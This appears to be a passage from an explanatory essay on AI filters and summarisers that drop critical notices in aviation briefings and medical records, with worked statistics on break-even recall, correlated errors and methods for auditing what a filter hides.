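People in the path of the hazard sometimes notice when nobody else has, as a waiting pilot did at San Francisco and runway workers did at Melbourne. They could see that something was wrong without knowing what was in the crew's briefing, but only once the plane was already there.

Patients can sometimes find an error sooner, because many can read their notes and they know their own history. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* reports a Reddit post by a physician assistant who was on medical leave with a serious illness. The AI-written notes from their own appointments gave wrong start dates for symptoms and recorded new problems as long-standing ones. This is a single online post, and most patients don't have the poster's training. Patients might also spot a wrong date more easily than the absence of a doctor's warning about a drug.

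Airline passengers have no comparable chance. They don't receive the crew's briefing and wouldn't know what it should contain.

### Why incident reports undercount omissions

Most dropped notices cause no event, so nobody investigates. The crew can't report the missing notice either, because they don't know that it existed.

Even when something goes wrong, the operator may not connect it to the missing notice. Neither Melbourne crew did at the time. A doctor who prescribes a drug without seeing the allergy warning may likewise attribute the patient's reaction to the illness.

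An investigator working backwards from an event needs to know what the operator's screen showed. For Air Canada 759, the NTSB could identify the page that listed the closure because it had the flight release. An app that generates or reorders text may show something different by the time the investigator opens it, as ClearNOTAMs does for a pilot who has reported an error. Without a record of the earlier display, an investigator could have trouble telling whether the software dropped a detail or the pilot overlooked it.

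The pilot's memory may not be reliable evidence of what the briefing showed. In the simulated flights, Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who normally sees runway closures at the top of the briefing might sincerely remember checking that there were none, whatever the screen showed.

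Omissions are also harder to prove. Fox and colleagues audited commercial note-writing tools and found 1,284 possible omissions. Only 6.1% survived an AI panel that tried to reject them, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. A note is false if it describes an examination that never took place, but to prove an omission, somebody has to argue that the missing detail belonged in the note. A sceptical reviewer can often reply that a short note has to leave things out.

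These effects can make a tool's most common fault look minor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a summariser makes 1,000 serious omissions and 100 serious distortions in a year. Readers notice 2% of the omissions and half of the distortions, and they report one in five of the errors they notice. The vendor then receives 4 reports of omissions and 10 of distortions. If it sets priorities by counting reports, it will work on distortions first, although omissions are ten times as common.

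## When a filter makes readers safer and when it does not

A filter that drops some critical notices can still leave pilots and doctors better informed than they would be without it. The case for filtering has three premises:

1. Readers of the full list already miss critical notices.
2. Readers miss fewer of the critical notices on a shorter list.
3. The filter drops fewer critical notices than readers would have missed.

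Some algebra shows how large these effects have to be, and that the third premise is slightly too lenient.

### The break-even recall

Let *m*₀ be the share of critical notices that readers miss on the full list, *m*₁ the share they miss among the critical notices on the short list, and *r* the filter's recall. Readers of the full list catch 1 − *m*₀ of all critical notices. With the filter, a critical notice has to reach the short list and then register with the reader, which happens to *r*(1 − *m*₁) of them. If nobody ever reads the hidden notices, the filter helps when

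*r*(1 − *m*₁) > 1 − *m*₀, or equivalently *r* > (1 − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₁).

Suppose readers miss 10% of critical notices on the full list and 2% of those on the short one. The filter then makes readers safer only if its recall exceeds 0.90/0.98, or about 91.8%. A filter that dropped 9% of critical notices would satisfy the third premise, since 9% is less than 10%, but it would do harm because readers would also miss 2% of the critical notices it showed.

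Careful readers are much harder to help. If a reader misses 1% on the full list and 0.5% on the short one, the filter helps only if its recall exceeds 99.5%. If the same reader misses 2% on the short list, recall would have to exceed 101%, so no filter can help. Readers could do worse on a short list if they trusted the filter and skimmed, or if its summaries left out the hours of a closure.

The same tool can therefore help one airline and harm another. With a recall of 95% and an *m*₁ of 2%, readers catch 93.1% of critical notices and miss 6.9%. The filter helps crews who used to miss more than that and harms crews who used to miss less.

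### What readers miss on long and short lists

The value of *m*₀ for pilots is unknown. If it were as low as the Melbourne estimate of about 1 in 900, a filter would need a recall of almost 99.9% even if its readers never overlooked anything.

Doctors in the Seoul emergency department failed to follow 15 of 28 appropriate alerts. If each of those counts as a miss, *m*₀ was 54%, and a filter that cut *m*₁ to 20% would need a recall of only 58%. The figures are rough because there were so few alerts, but they suggest that an imperfect filter is much more likely to help in a hospital where doctors dismiss nearly everything.

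The best evidence that people read a list better when more of its items matter comes from mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the 100 added cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives similar laboratory figures, with people missing about 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time and 7% of those that appeared half the time.

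If readers miss 30% of cancers when 1% of cases have cancer, and 12% when 50% do, a filter that raised the share from 1% to 50% could drop a fifth of the cancers without increasing the total missed. But most filters could not raise the share nearly that much. Evans and colleagues raised it from about 0.3% to 1% by planting cancer cases, and they thought this was unlikely to have changed how the radiologists read.

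Some of the improvement may also come from readers flagging problems more readily. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 exams, half of them with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists caught 64% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the healthy women. In the study session, other radiologists caught 84% but wrongly flagged 33%. This trade-off might suit pilots better than screening, since a pilot can check a runway length in a minute, while a false alarm at screening sends a healthy woman for more tests.

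The Dutch intensive care trial is the nearest equivalent for alerts, but it can't isolate the effect of a shorter list because some of its units had no list before the trial.

### A filter for mammograms

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) worked out a break-even point from real cases. They used 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read without a filter. The radiologists had missed the cancer in 148 of the 864 women diagnosed within a year, so *m*₀ was 17.1%. The team then scored every mammogram with an AI model and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not seen the low-scoring ones.

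| | Hide 36% of mammograms | Hide 75% of mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers hidden | 49 | 223 |
| Recall | 94.3% | 74.2% |
| Hidden cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers still shown that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

If the hospital hid 75% of the mammograms, it would miss 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists who read the rest perfectly would find only 66 more, so no improvement in reading could make up for the filter. If the hospital hid 36%, radiologists would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed before (23%) to make up for those the filter hid.

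Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration and say that the true rate is unknown. It may well be lower. Hiding 36% of the mammograms raises the share of the remaining ones with cancer from 0.76% to 1.1%, a smaller rise than the one Evans and colleagues thought unlikely to matter. Any gain would probably have to come from the lighter workload.

These figures also show how a vendor could overestimate the benefit of its filter. Before any filtering, radiologists had missed 17.1% of all the cancers but only 10.3% of those that the stricter filter would have shown them, because the cancers with high scores were easier to see. A vendor that compared the miss rate on the full list of notices with the miss rate on the short list would credit the filter with this kind of difference. To avoid this, it has to compare misses on the same notices in both lists.

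A trial published in March 2026 tested a similar filter on 31,301 women, applying both methods to each woman's mammogram. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the AI strategy treated low-risk exams as normal without a radiologist, and radiologists double-read the rest with AI support. Their workload fell by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy found about 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests.

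Both methods covered the same women, so we can use the number of cancers each found to compare the two sides of the inequality. The left side, *r*(1 − *m*₁), was about 1.15 times the right side, 1 − *m*₀. This is good evidence that a filter can beat full reading, but it doesn't show that the shorter list was the reason, because the AI also helped radiologists with the exams they did read.

No study appears to have measured *m*₀, *m*₁ and *r* together for NOTAMs or clinical alerts. EUROCONTROL has published *r* for its own tool, but not how many relevant notices its staff miss with or without the tool.

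### Notices that readers might still see

If a filter demotes notices instead of hiding them, let *s* be the share of demoted critical notices that readers catch anyway. The filter then helps when

*r*(1 − *m*₁) + (1 − *r*)*s* > 1 − *m*₀.

With *m*₀ at 10% and *m*₁ at 2%, an *s* of 50% lowers the required recall from 91.8% to 83.3%. But *s* depends on readers both opening the supplement and spotting the notice there. If one pilot in five opens it and half of those spot the notice, *s* is 10% and the required recall falls only to 90.9%.

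Readers may also search the demoted notices less well than they would a plain list. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that computer markings on mammograms helped people when the markings were right and hurt when they were wrong. In her own experiment, people missed fewer targets overall if they searched the image before seeing the markings. A pilot could use a filter the same way, as a check after reading the full list, but this would save no time.

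A demoted notice can also be read too late. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* warns that scans an AI wrongly rates as normal go to the back of the queue, and it found no clear evidence on how long they wait or whether patients are harmed. A notice about the departure runway counts as a miss if it is in the supplement and the pilot opens the supplement only after take-off.

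Demotion seems to have worked well in Swedish breast screening. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read the exams that the AI rated low-risk. Cancers that emerged between screenings, including those that screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial showed only that the AI method was no worse. A radiologist still had to read every demoted exam, but nobody has to open a supplement.

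### Thirty crews, one filter

The inequality depends only on the average number of misses, not on whether they happen together. Suppose 30 crews a night take off from a shortened runway. In one case, each crew reads the full list and independently overlooks the notice 1% of the time. In the other, all 30 crews share a filter that drops the notice on 1% of nights, and the crews never overlook anything it shows.

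| | Separate readers | Shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses per night | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one crew misses the notice | 26% | 1% |
| Chance that all 30 miss it | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 100 |

When each crew reads the notices separately, some crews will almost certainly know about the works and can warn others, for instance by mentioning the short runway on the radio. Even if the notice were so badly written that each crew had a 50% chance of missing it, all 30 would miss it only about once in a billion nights. With the shared filter, all 30 miss it one night in every hundred.

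The shared filter does have fewer nights with any misses. If every miss led to an overrun and the airport stopped departures after the first, overruns would happen on 26% of nights with separate readers and on 1% with the shared filter. Clustered misses are therefore most dangerous when nobody notices the first one, or when avoiding an accident depends on another crew having read the notice.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each does better by using the shared ranking, but together they may hire better people if each uses its own. The proof doesn't carry over directly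 to notices, because firms compete for candidates, whereas any number of crews can act on the same notice. In both cases, though, independent judges have more information between them than one judge has.

Buying filters from different vendors might not restore that independence. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems sharing training data reliably gave more uniform outcomes, though results for systems built on a shared model were mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models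 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Taking a vote among models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an exam requires a single answer and nobody knows in advance which model will be right. A filter has an easier task because it can show a notice if any model flags it as critical. That would improve recall but cause more false alarms.

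Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the critics exaggerate. People make correlated errors too, and a single algorithm can combine the information that separate ones would have used. In their hiring simulations, firms sharing an algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did better than firms using those estimates separately. They also suggest that a shared algorithm may make faults easier to find and fix. This is an advantage for notices, since one correction would reach all 30 crews, but someone has to discover the fault first.

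### What a miss should cost

False alarms take up time, and in hospitals they wake patients. These harms need to be weighed separately because *m*₀ and *m*₁ already include the effect of false alarms on how often readers miss critical notices, but not these other harms.

A contest in 2015 put a number on the trade-off. In *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) describe how teams wrote programs to silence false alarms from bedside heart monitors. The alarms were for life-threatening rhythms, and experts had labelled each one true or false. The score was

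100 × (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *FP* + 5*FN*).

*TP* and *FP* are the true and false alarms that the program let through, *TN* is the false alarms it silenced, and *FN* is the true alarms it silenced. Each silenced true alarm therefore counts five times in the denominator.

When programs could use an extra 30 seconds of data, Fallet's team scored 85.04 and Plešinger's 84.96, although their programs behaved quite differently. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 alarms, of which 31% are true, as in the contest's test set. It then adds up the errors, using different weights for a silenced true alarm.

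| | Fallet | Plešinger |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms silenced | 3 | 16 |
| False alarms let through | 137 | 82 |
| Cost if a silenced true alarm counts once | 140 | 98 |
| Cost if it counts 5 times | 153 | 161 |
| Cost if it counts 20 times | 200 | 396 |

Choosing Fallet's program means 55 more false alarms and about 13 fewer silenced emergencies. If one silenced emergency counts as much as five false alarms, the two options come out nearly equal, though many nurses and patients would probably find the choice easy.

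The weight also wouldn't work for notices, because critical notices are much rarer than true alarms were in the contest. If 1% of notices were critical, a filter that hid every notice would score 95 on the PhysioNet formula, and one that showed every notice would score 1.

Under a simple weighting where a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, the filter should hide any notice whose chance of being critical is below 1/(*w* + 1). A weight of five would hide every notice with less than a one-in-six chance. To keep a notice with a one-in-1,000 chance, the weight has to be at least 999. At five seconds a notice, readers would spend about 83 minutes on such notices for each critical one they found, which seems reasonable if it prevents a runway overrun.

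### Who should choose the weight

Clifford and colleagues explain why they penalised silenced emergencies heavily, but not why they set the penalty at five. Researchers kept using the same score, and years later *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* judged a new filter by it. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, which describes a later contest, is more explicit that its scoring values were a choice, and says that a hospital system can change them to fit its own preferences.

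Vendors are badly placed to choose the weight, because most of the complaints they hear are about clutter, and they would tend to lower it over time. An airline or hospital knows its own work better, but it also benefits from the time saved. The workers on the runway at Melbourne bore much of the risk and had no say in how either airline sorted its notices.

Bernstein and colleagues think several parties should decide the thresholds for mammograms, taking account of patients' preferences, the law and the supply of radiologists. They also suggest a simpler rule for regulators, under which a filter may hide only as many cases as it can without increasing the total number of missed cancers. For notices, this would require *r*(1 − *m*₁) to be at least 1 − *m*₀. Nobody would have to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, but the airline or hospital would have to measure how well its own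 people read notices with and without the filter.

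## How to audit what a filter leaves out

An auditor who checks only the notices a filter showed can measure its precision but not its recall. In the invented table of 10,000 notices, precision would be 9.5% whether the filter had hidden 5 critical notices or 500.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a test's results mainly for the patients who tested positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the test then looks more sensitive than it is, because few of its false negatives come to light. (Sensitivity is the medical word for recall.)

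Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A hospital scans 500 patients for cancer, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50 of them. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

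In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Among patients with abnormal scans, 75 biopsies found 50 cancers, so all 100 patients would have about 67. Among patients with normal scans, 40 biopsies found 5 cancers, so all 400 patients would have 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

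The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. An airline that learns about hidden notices from incidents and complaints can't make a similar assumption, because it hears only about the few misses that became visible.

The correction is also unstable when few misses are found. If the biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

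### Sampling the discard pile

The direct remedy is to have qualified people read a random sample of the hidden notices. Lawyers do this when they use software to search a company's files for documents they must give to the other side. Their term for the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the "elusion rate". In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found such sampling reasonable even for a simple keyword search. The defendants had objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it.

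A filter can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall. If 60 of the 9,000 hidden notices were critical, elusion would be only 0.67%, but the filter would have shown just 95 of 155 critical notices, a recall of 61%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, warns lawyers not to mistake low elusion for good recall. In a similar example it works through, lawyers sample 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, again 0.67%. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%.

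Auditors will often find no critical notices in their sample. If a share *p* of the hidden notices is critical, the chance that a random sample of *n* hidden notices contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

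The table applies the rule to the 9,000 hidden notices, given that the filter showed 95 critical ones.

| Notices sampled, all clean | Critical notices that could remain | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 91% |
| 5,400 | 5 | 95% |

If a sample of 300 discarded notices contains no critical ones, the filter could still be hiding nearly half of all critical notices. A sample of the same size can miss more in a larger pile. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, reports a check of 200 of the 980,323 papers dropped by an early screening step. None belonged in the survey, but by the rule of three, the pile could still have contained up to about 14,700 that did.

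The rule slightly overstates how many notices to read when the sample is a large part of the pile, because each clean notice leaves fewer unread ones. If 5 of the 9,000 hidden notices are critical, a sample of about 4,000, rather than 5,400, is enough to leave only a 5% chance of missing all of them. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, uses the exact formula for this situation, the hypergeometric bound, to test whether at least 95% of the excluded records were correctly excluded. Applied here, that standard would allow 450 critical notices among the 9,000.

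Requiring a sample with no critical notices is also a mistake, because a good filter can fail that test. The filter in the invented table hid 5 critical notices, so an auditor who read 4,000 of the hidden notices would find at least one of the 5 about 95% of the time. It is better to estimate recall from the number of critical notices found. If the auditor reads 2,000 hidden notices and finds one that is critical, the best estimate for the whole pile is 4.5 critical notices, which puts recall at about 95%, with an interval from 81% to 99%.

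Lawyers have sometimes chosen sample sizes by habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, a sample size large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Two percent of 9,000 notices is 180, more than all the critical notices in the table. The real margin is much smaller when few discards are relevant, but it still applies to elusion, not recall. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and commentators have exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall.

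Reviewers of the sample need the flight plan as well as the notice, because a notice is critical only for particular flights. They also shouldn't know what the filter decided. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered that companies using review software mix 500 documents marked as relevant, 500 that a person had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that reviewers then look at the cases where they disagree with the original decision and log any change of mind.

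### Sampling by risk

A missed runway closure costs more than a missed notice about a parking stand, so auditors can read more of the notices where a miss would be worst. Suppose they divide the 9,000 hidden notices into three groups and find no critical notices in any of the samples:

| Subject of the hidden notices | Hidden | Read | Critical notices that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 600 | 600 | 0 |
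| Approaches, navigation aids and airspace | 2,400 | 600 | 12 |
| Everything else | 6,000 | 300 | 60 |

After 1,500 readings, the auditors know the filter hid no critical runway notice, provided they judged each one correctly. A simple random sample of 1,500 would reduce the upper limit for the whole pile from about 60 to 18, but all 18 could be runway notices. Simple sampling would take about 4,000 readings to bring that number below 5. Sampling by risk saves effort only because the auditors accept more doubt about the less dangerous notices.

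Auditors should not use the filter's own tags to group notices for sampling. If the filter hid a runway closure because it was mistagged as a parking notice, the closure would fall into the group they sample least. They could instead group notices by searching the source text for runway numbers and words such as "closed", "displaced" and "reduced".

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) gives an example from a literature survey. A second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories. Seven of them (5.7%) belonged in the survey. Because small categories were over-represented in the sample, the researchers weighted each category by its size, which lowered the estimated error rate to 4.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. This implied about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 that nobody had rechecked, and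 a recall of 98.6%.

That recall covers only the papers that the original search returned. An audit of a NOTAM filter likewise covers only the notices that reach the filter. It would miss, for instance, notices that the US system rejects for being too long.

Auditors can also group rejected notices by how confident the filter was. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) sampled papers that a language model had rejected with medium confidence more heavily than those rejected with high confidence, and flagged 9 of the 60 medium-confidence papers for further review. Sampling this way is efficient if the filter makes more mistakes when it is less confident, but a filter can be confidently wrong about a notice unlike any it has handled before.

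### Planting notices

Auditors can add notices they already know to be critical and check whether the filter drops them, rather than searching for rare misses. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice spotting them, and the results also identify screeners who miss too many of the projected images. Many countries require such systems.

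Suppose auditors plant 60 critical notices and the filter shows 57. Its estimated recall is 95%, with an interval of about 86% to 99%. To find 60 real critical notices at a base rate of 1%, the auditors would have to read about 6,000 incoming notices. Planting therefore takes much less reading than sampling, and it works just as well when the filter is very good.

The estimate holds only if the planted notices are as hard to handle as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that projected images can look unrealistic because of visual flaws or unlikely scenarios, which could make the tests less useful. An auditor who writes 60 straightforward notices saying that a runway is closed will overestimate how well the filter works. Some of the planted notices should have the awkward features of real notices, such as a closure split between two notices, as at Portland, or a shortened take-off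 distance under a headline about the opposite runway, as at Brisbane.

Auditors can also change the flight plan while keeping the notices the same. Delaying a flight by an hour may turn an irrelevant closure into a critical one, as happened with Air Canada 759. If the filter's output doesn't change after such a delay, the filter probably isn't using the flight's current times.

Auditors should plant fake notices in a copy of the system, because a fake closure in the live system could divert a real flight. This tests the filter but not the pilots who read its output. To test both, an airline could put fake notices into briefings for simulator sessions and record what the pilots do. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of hazard the testers thought to include.

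### Comparing two filters

Two filters can provide an estimate of how many critical notices both of them missed. Suppose one filter finds 90 critical notices and another finds 80, and 75 are on both lists. The second filter found 75 of the first one's 90, or 83%. If it found the same share of all critical notices, its 80 finds imply a total of 80/0.83, or about 96. In general,

estimated total = (finds by A × finds by B) / finds by both.

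Between them the filters found 95 different notices, so the estimate suggests that about one notice was missed by both. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch again.

The method assumes that a notice missed by one filter is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Suppose there are 120 critical notices, and 24 are worded in a way that neither filter can handle. The first filter could still find 90 and the second 80, with 75 found by both, and the estimated total would still be 96. The auditors would then credit the first filter with a recall of 94% when the true figure is 75%. Filters that share more blind spots agree more often, which raises the estimated recall of both.

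*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four screening methods, involving people and language models, all dropped the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. When the researchers reread these 13, they found 11 clearly irrelevant but would have wanted to see the full text of the other two. Nobody read the full text of the remaining 196, so agreement among the four methods doesn't prove that those records were irrelevant.

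With three or more filters, auditors can count the notices that only one filter found. If there are many, all the filters have probably missed others. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this kind of method to decide when people can stop searching a set of documents. In simulations, a cautious version matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading. Adding filters doesn't fix shared blind spots, though, if they are all language models trained on similar data. Pairing a rule-based program with a human reader would work better.

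### Replaying accidents

A vendor can also run its filter on the notices and flight plans from past accidents and near misses, starting with the incidents at San Francisco, Portland, Melbourne and Brisbane. Each replay should include changes to the flight plan in the order they happened, so the Air Canada replay has to include the original arrival time and then the delay. The Brisbane replay should include the captain's choice of intersection.

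These replays are good at exposing a specific fault, such as a relevance test that considers only the plane's weight, but they measure recall poorly. Even if the four cases were a random sample of critical notices, a filter that showed the right notice in all four could still have a recall as low as 47%. They are not a random sample, because all four are cases where earlier filters or readers failed.

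Famous cases may be in a language model's training data, along with the investigators' conclusions. Auditors can change the airports, runway numbers and dates to make the cases harder to recognise. They should also include similar flights for which the notice didn't matter, because otherwise a filter that shows everything would get a perfect score.

### Running silently before launch

In a silent trial, the software processes live cases, but staff don't see its output. They keep using the full list, so the software can't cause a miss, and the developers can record what it would have hidden. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital trial of this kind, in which researchers reviewed the AI's results afterwards. The radiologists never saw what the AI had flagged, so they couldn't rely on it too much.

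Silent trials can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 on old data but 0.50 on live patients. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

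A silent trial of a NOTAM filter, in which people still see the full list, would give auditors a record of what people did with the notices the filter would have hidden. Such records become scarce after launch. If a dispatcher changed a flight's fuel or route because of one of these notices, it was critical. But crews overlook some critical notices even on the full list, so this record will undercount the filter's misses, and auditors still need to sample the notices marked for hiding. A silent trial also can't show whether pilots would read a shorter list more carefully.

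EUROCONTROL's tool is unusually easy to audit because staff still read every notice. An airline whose filter hides notices could keep a little of this advantage by giving the full list to a few randomly chosen flights. Random selection would let the airline extend the results to all its flights without the bias that comes from relying on incident reports.

There is little formal guidance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy AI, found that the methods of silent trials vary and that nobody has standardised them.

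### Rechecking after a change

An audit covers one version of a filter and one kind of input. Its results may no longer apply if the vendor replaces the language model, an airline changes its list of critical tags, or a country changes how it formats its notices. The kidney model shows how much damage a new format can do.

Repeating a full audit every time the filter changes would take a lot of work. Auditors can instead run the old and new versions on the same week's notices and read only those the two versions treat differently. Suppose the new version hides 150 notices that the old one showed and shows 120 that the old one hid. If the auditors find 4 critical notices among the 150 and 1 among the 120, the new version shows 3 fewer critical notices. If there were 100 critical notices in all, its recall is three percentage points lower. The auditors need to read only 270 notices to learn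 this, because notices that both versions treat alike can't affect the difference. This check can't find critical notices that both versions hide, because the auditors don't read those.

The vendor should also keep a fixed set of planted notices and known misses, and test the filter on it after every change. Developers will gradually tune the filter to any set they can see, so someone else needs to keep part of the set hidden from them.

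### AI models as auditors

An AI model can read all 9,000 hidden notices in minutes, but it can't do the whole audit. Suppose it flags 200 notices, and people read those and find 4 that are critical. Finding those four by random sampling would take far more work. But to show that few other critical notices remain, people still have to sample the 8,800 that the model didn't flag. If they sample 600 and find no critical notices, there could still be up to 44 among the 8,800.

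*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used this design to test an AI scanner that looked for rare violations in transcripts. The plan was for people to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. Reaching the target of 100 confirmed violations was still difficult, and the estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide intervals.

An auditor model also shares blind spots with a filter built on the same or a similar model. In the survey of urban heat research, the same language model rechecked 2,497 of its rejections under the same rules and recovered 25 papers. A separate audit that began with a random sample then led to 12 more, which the model had rejected twice.

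Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes doctors had covered in their own summaries, so they don't rely on a language model to decide what matters. For a new AI-written summary, this model picks the 100 sentences from the notes that a doctor would be most likely to cover, and a language model checks whether the summary contains them. This costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. When clinicians reviewed 25 hospital stays, they confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per stay found by this method, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model throughout.

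The smaller model learned from doctors' summaries, so it will tend to overlook whatever doctors usually leave out. It is also limited to 100 sentences. An average stay in the test data had about 220 sentences with some connection to the doctor's summary, so even a perfect ranking would leave more than half of them unchecked. The system is therefore a good way to find omissions, but it can't show that a summary has none.

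Before relying on any model as an auditor, developers should deliberately remove details from notices and count how many of the omissions it catches. They should remove one detail at a time, since Fu and colleagues found that 2025 models did worse when less was missing. Extra reasoning raised those models' scores by only 7.9%, although they wrote nearly three times as much text as the document contained. Newer models may do much better, and this test would show by how much.

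### Statistical guarantees for summaries

Sampling measures a filter after somebody has chosen its settings. Conformal methods work in the other direction, using labelled examples to choose a setting that meets a target. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied the idea to summaries made of sentences copied from a document. For flight briefings, it would work like this:

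1. Experts mark the critical notices in 100 past briefings.
2. A model gives every notice a score for importance.
3. For each briefing, software finds the highest cut-off that would still keep all the critical notices.
4. The software sorts the 100 cut-offs and uses the tenth lowest for new briefings.

If a new briefing resembles the old ones, its ideal cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the tenth lowest is 10/101, or just under 10%, so at least 90% of new briefings will keep every critical notice. This holds however bad the model's scores are, but worse scores require a lower cut-off, which makes the briefing longer.

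A stricter target needs more examples. To promise that only one briefing in 1,000 loses a critical notice, the airline would need at least 999 labelled briefings. Users can also relax the target, for instance by asking that most summaries keep at least 80% of the important sentences.

A filter that limits how many important sentences it loses may have to keep most of the text. Kuwahara and colleagues set a fairly loose target, under which one document in five could lose more than a fifth of its important sentences. Even so, with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method could remove only 14% to 49% of the sentences, depending on the type of document. It removed 37% from earnings-call transcripts, where a tenth of the sentences were important. The same cut would leave about 76 notices in a briefing of 120.

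The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- New briefings have to resemble the labelled ones. Examples from summer may not suit winter, when notices about snow and ice appear.
- Somebody has to decide what counts as important. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) points out that earlier methods typically rely on a language model with a prompt written for one definition of relevance. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and an administrator may want different details from the same record, and suggest a separate cut-off for each.
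- The summary has to use the original sentences. When Kuwahara and colleagues had a second model rewrite the chosen sentences more smoothly, the guarantee no longer applied and more important content was lost. This still worked better than asking a model to write a summary that kept a given share of the important content. That approach met the target for only 55% to 70% of summaries, when the goal was 80%.

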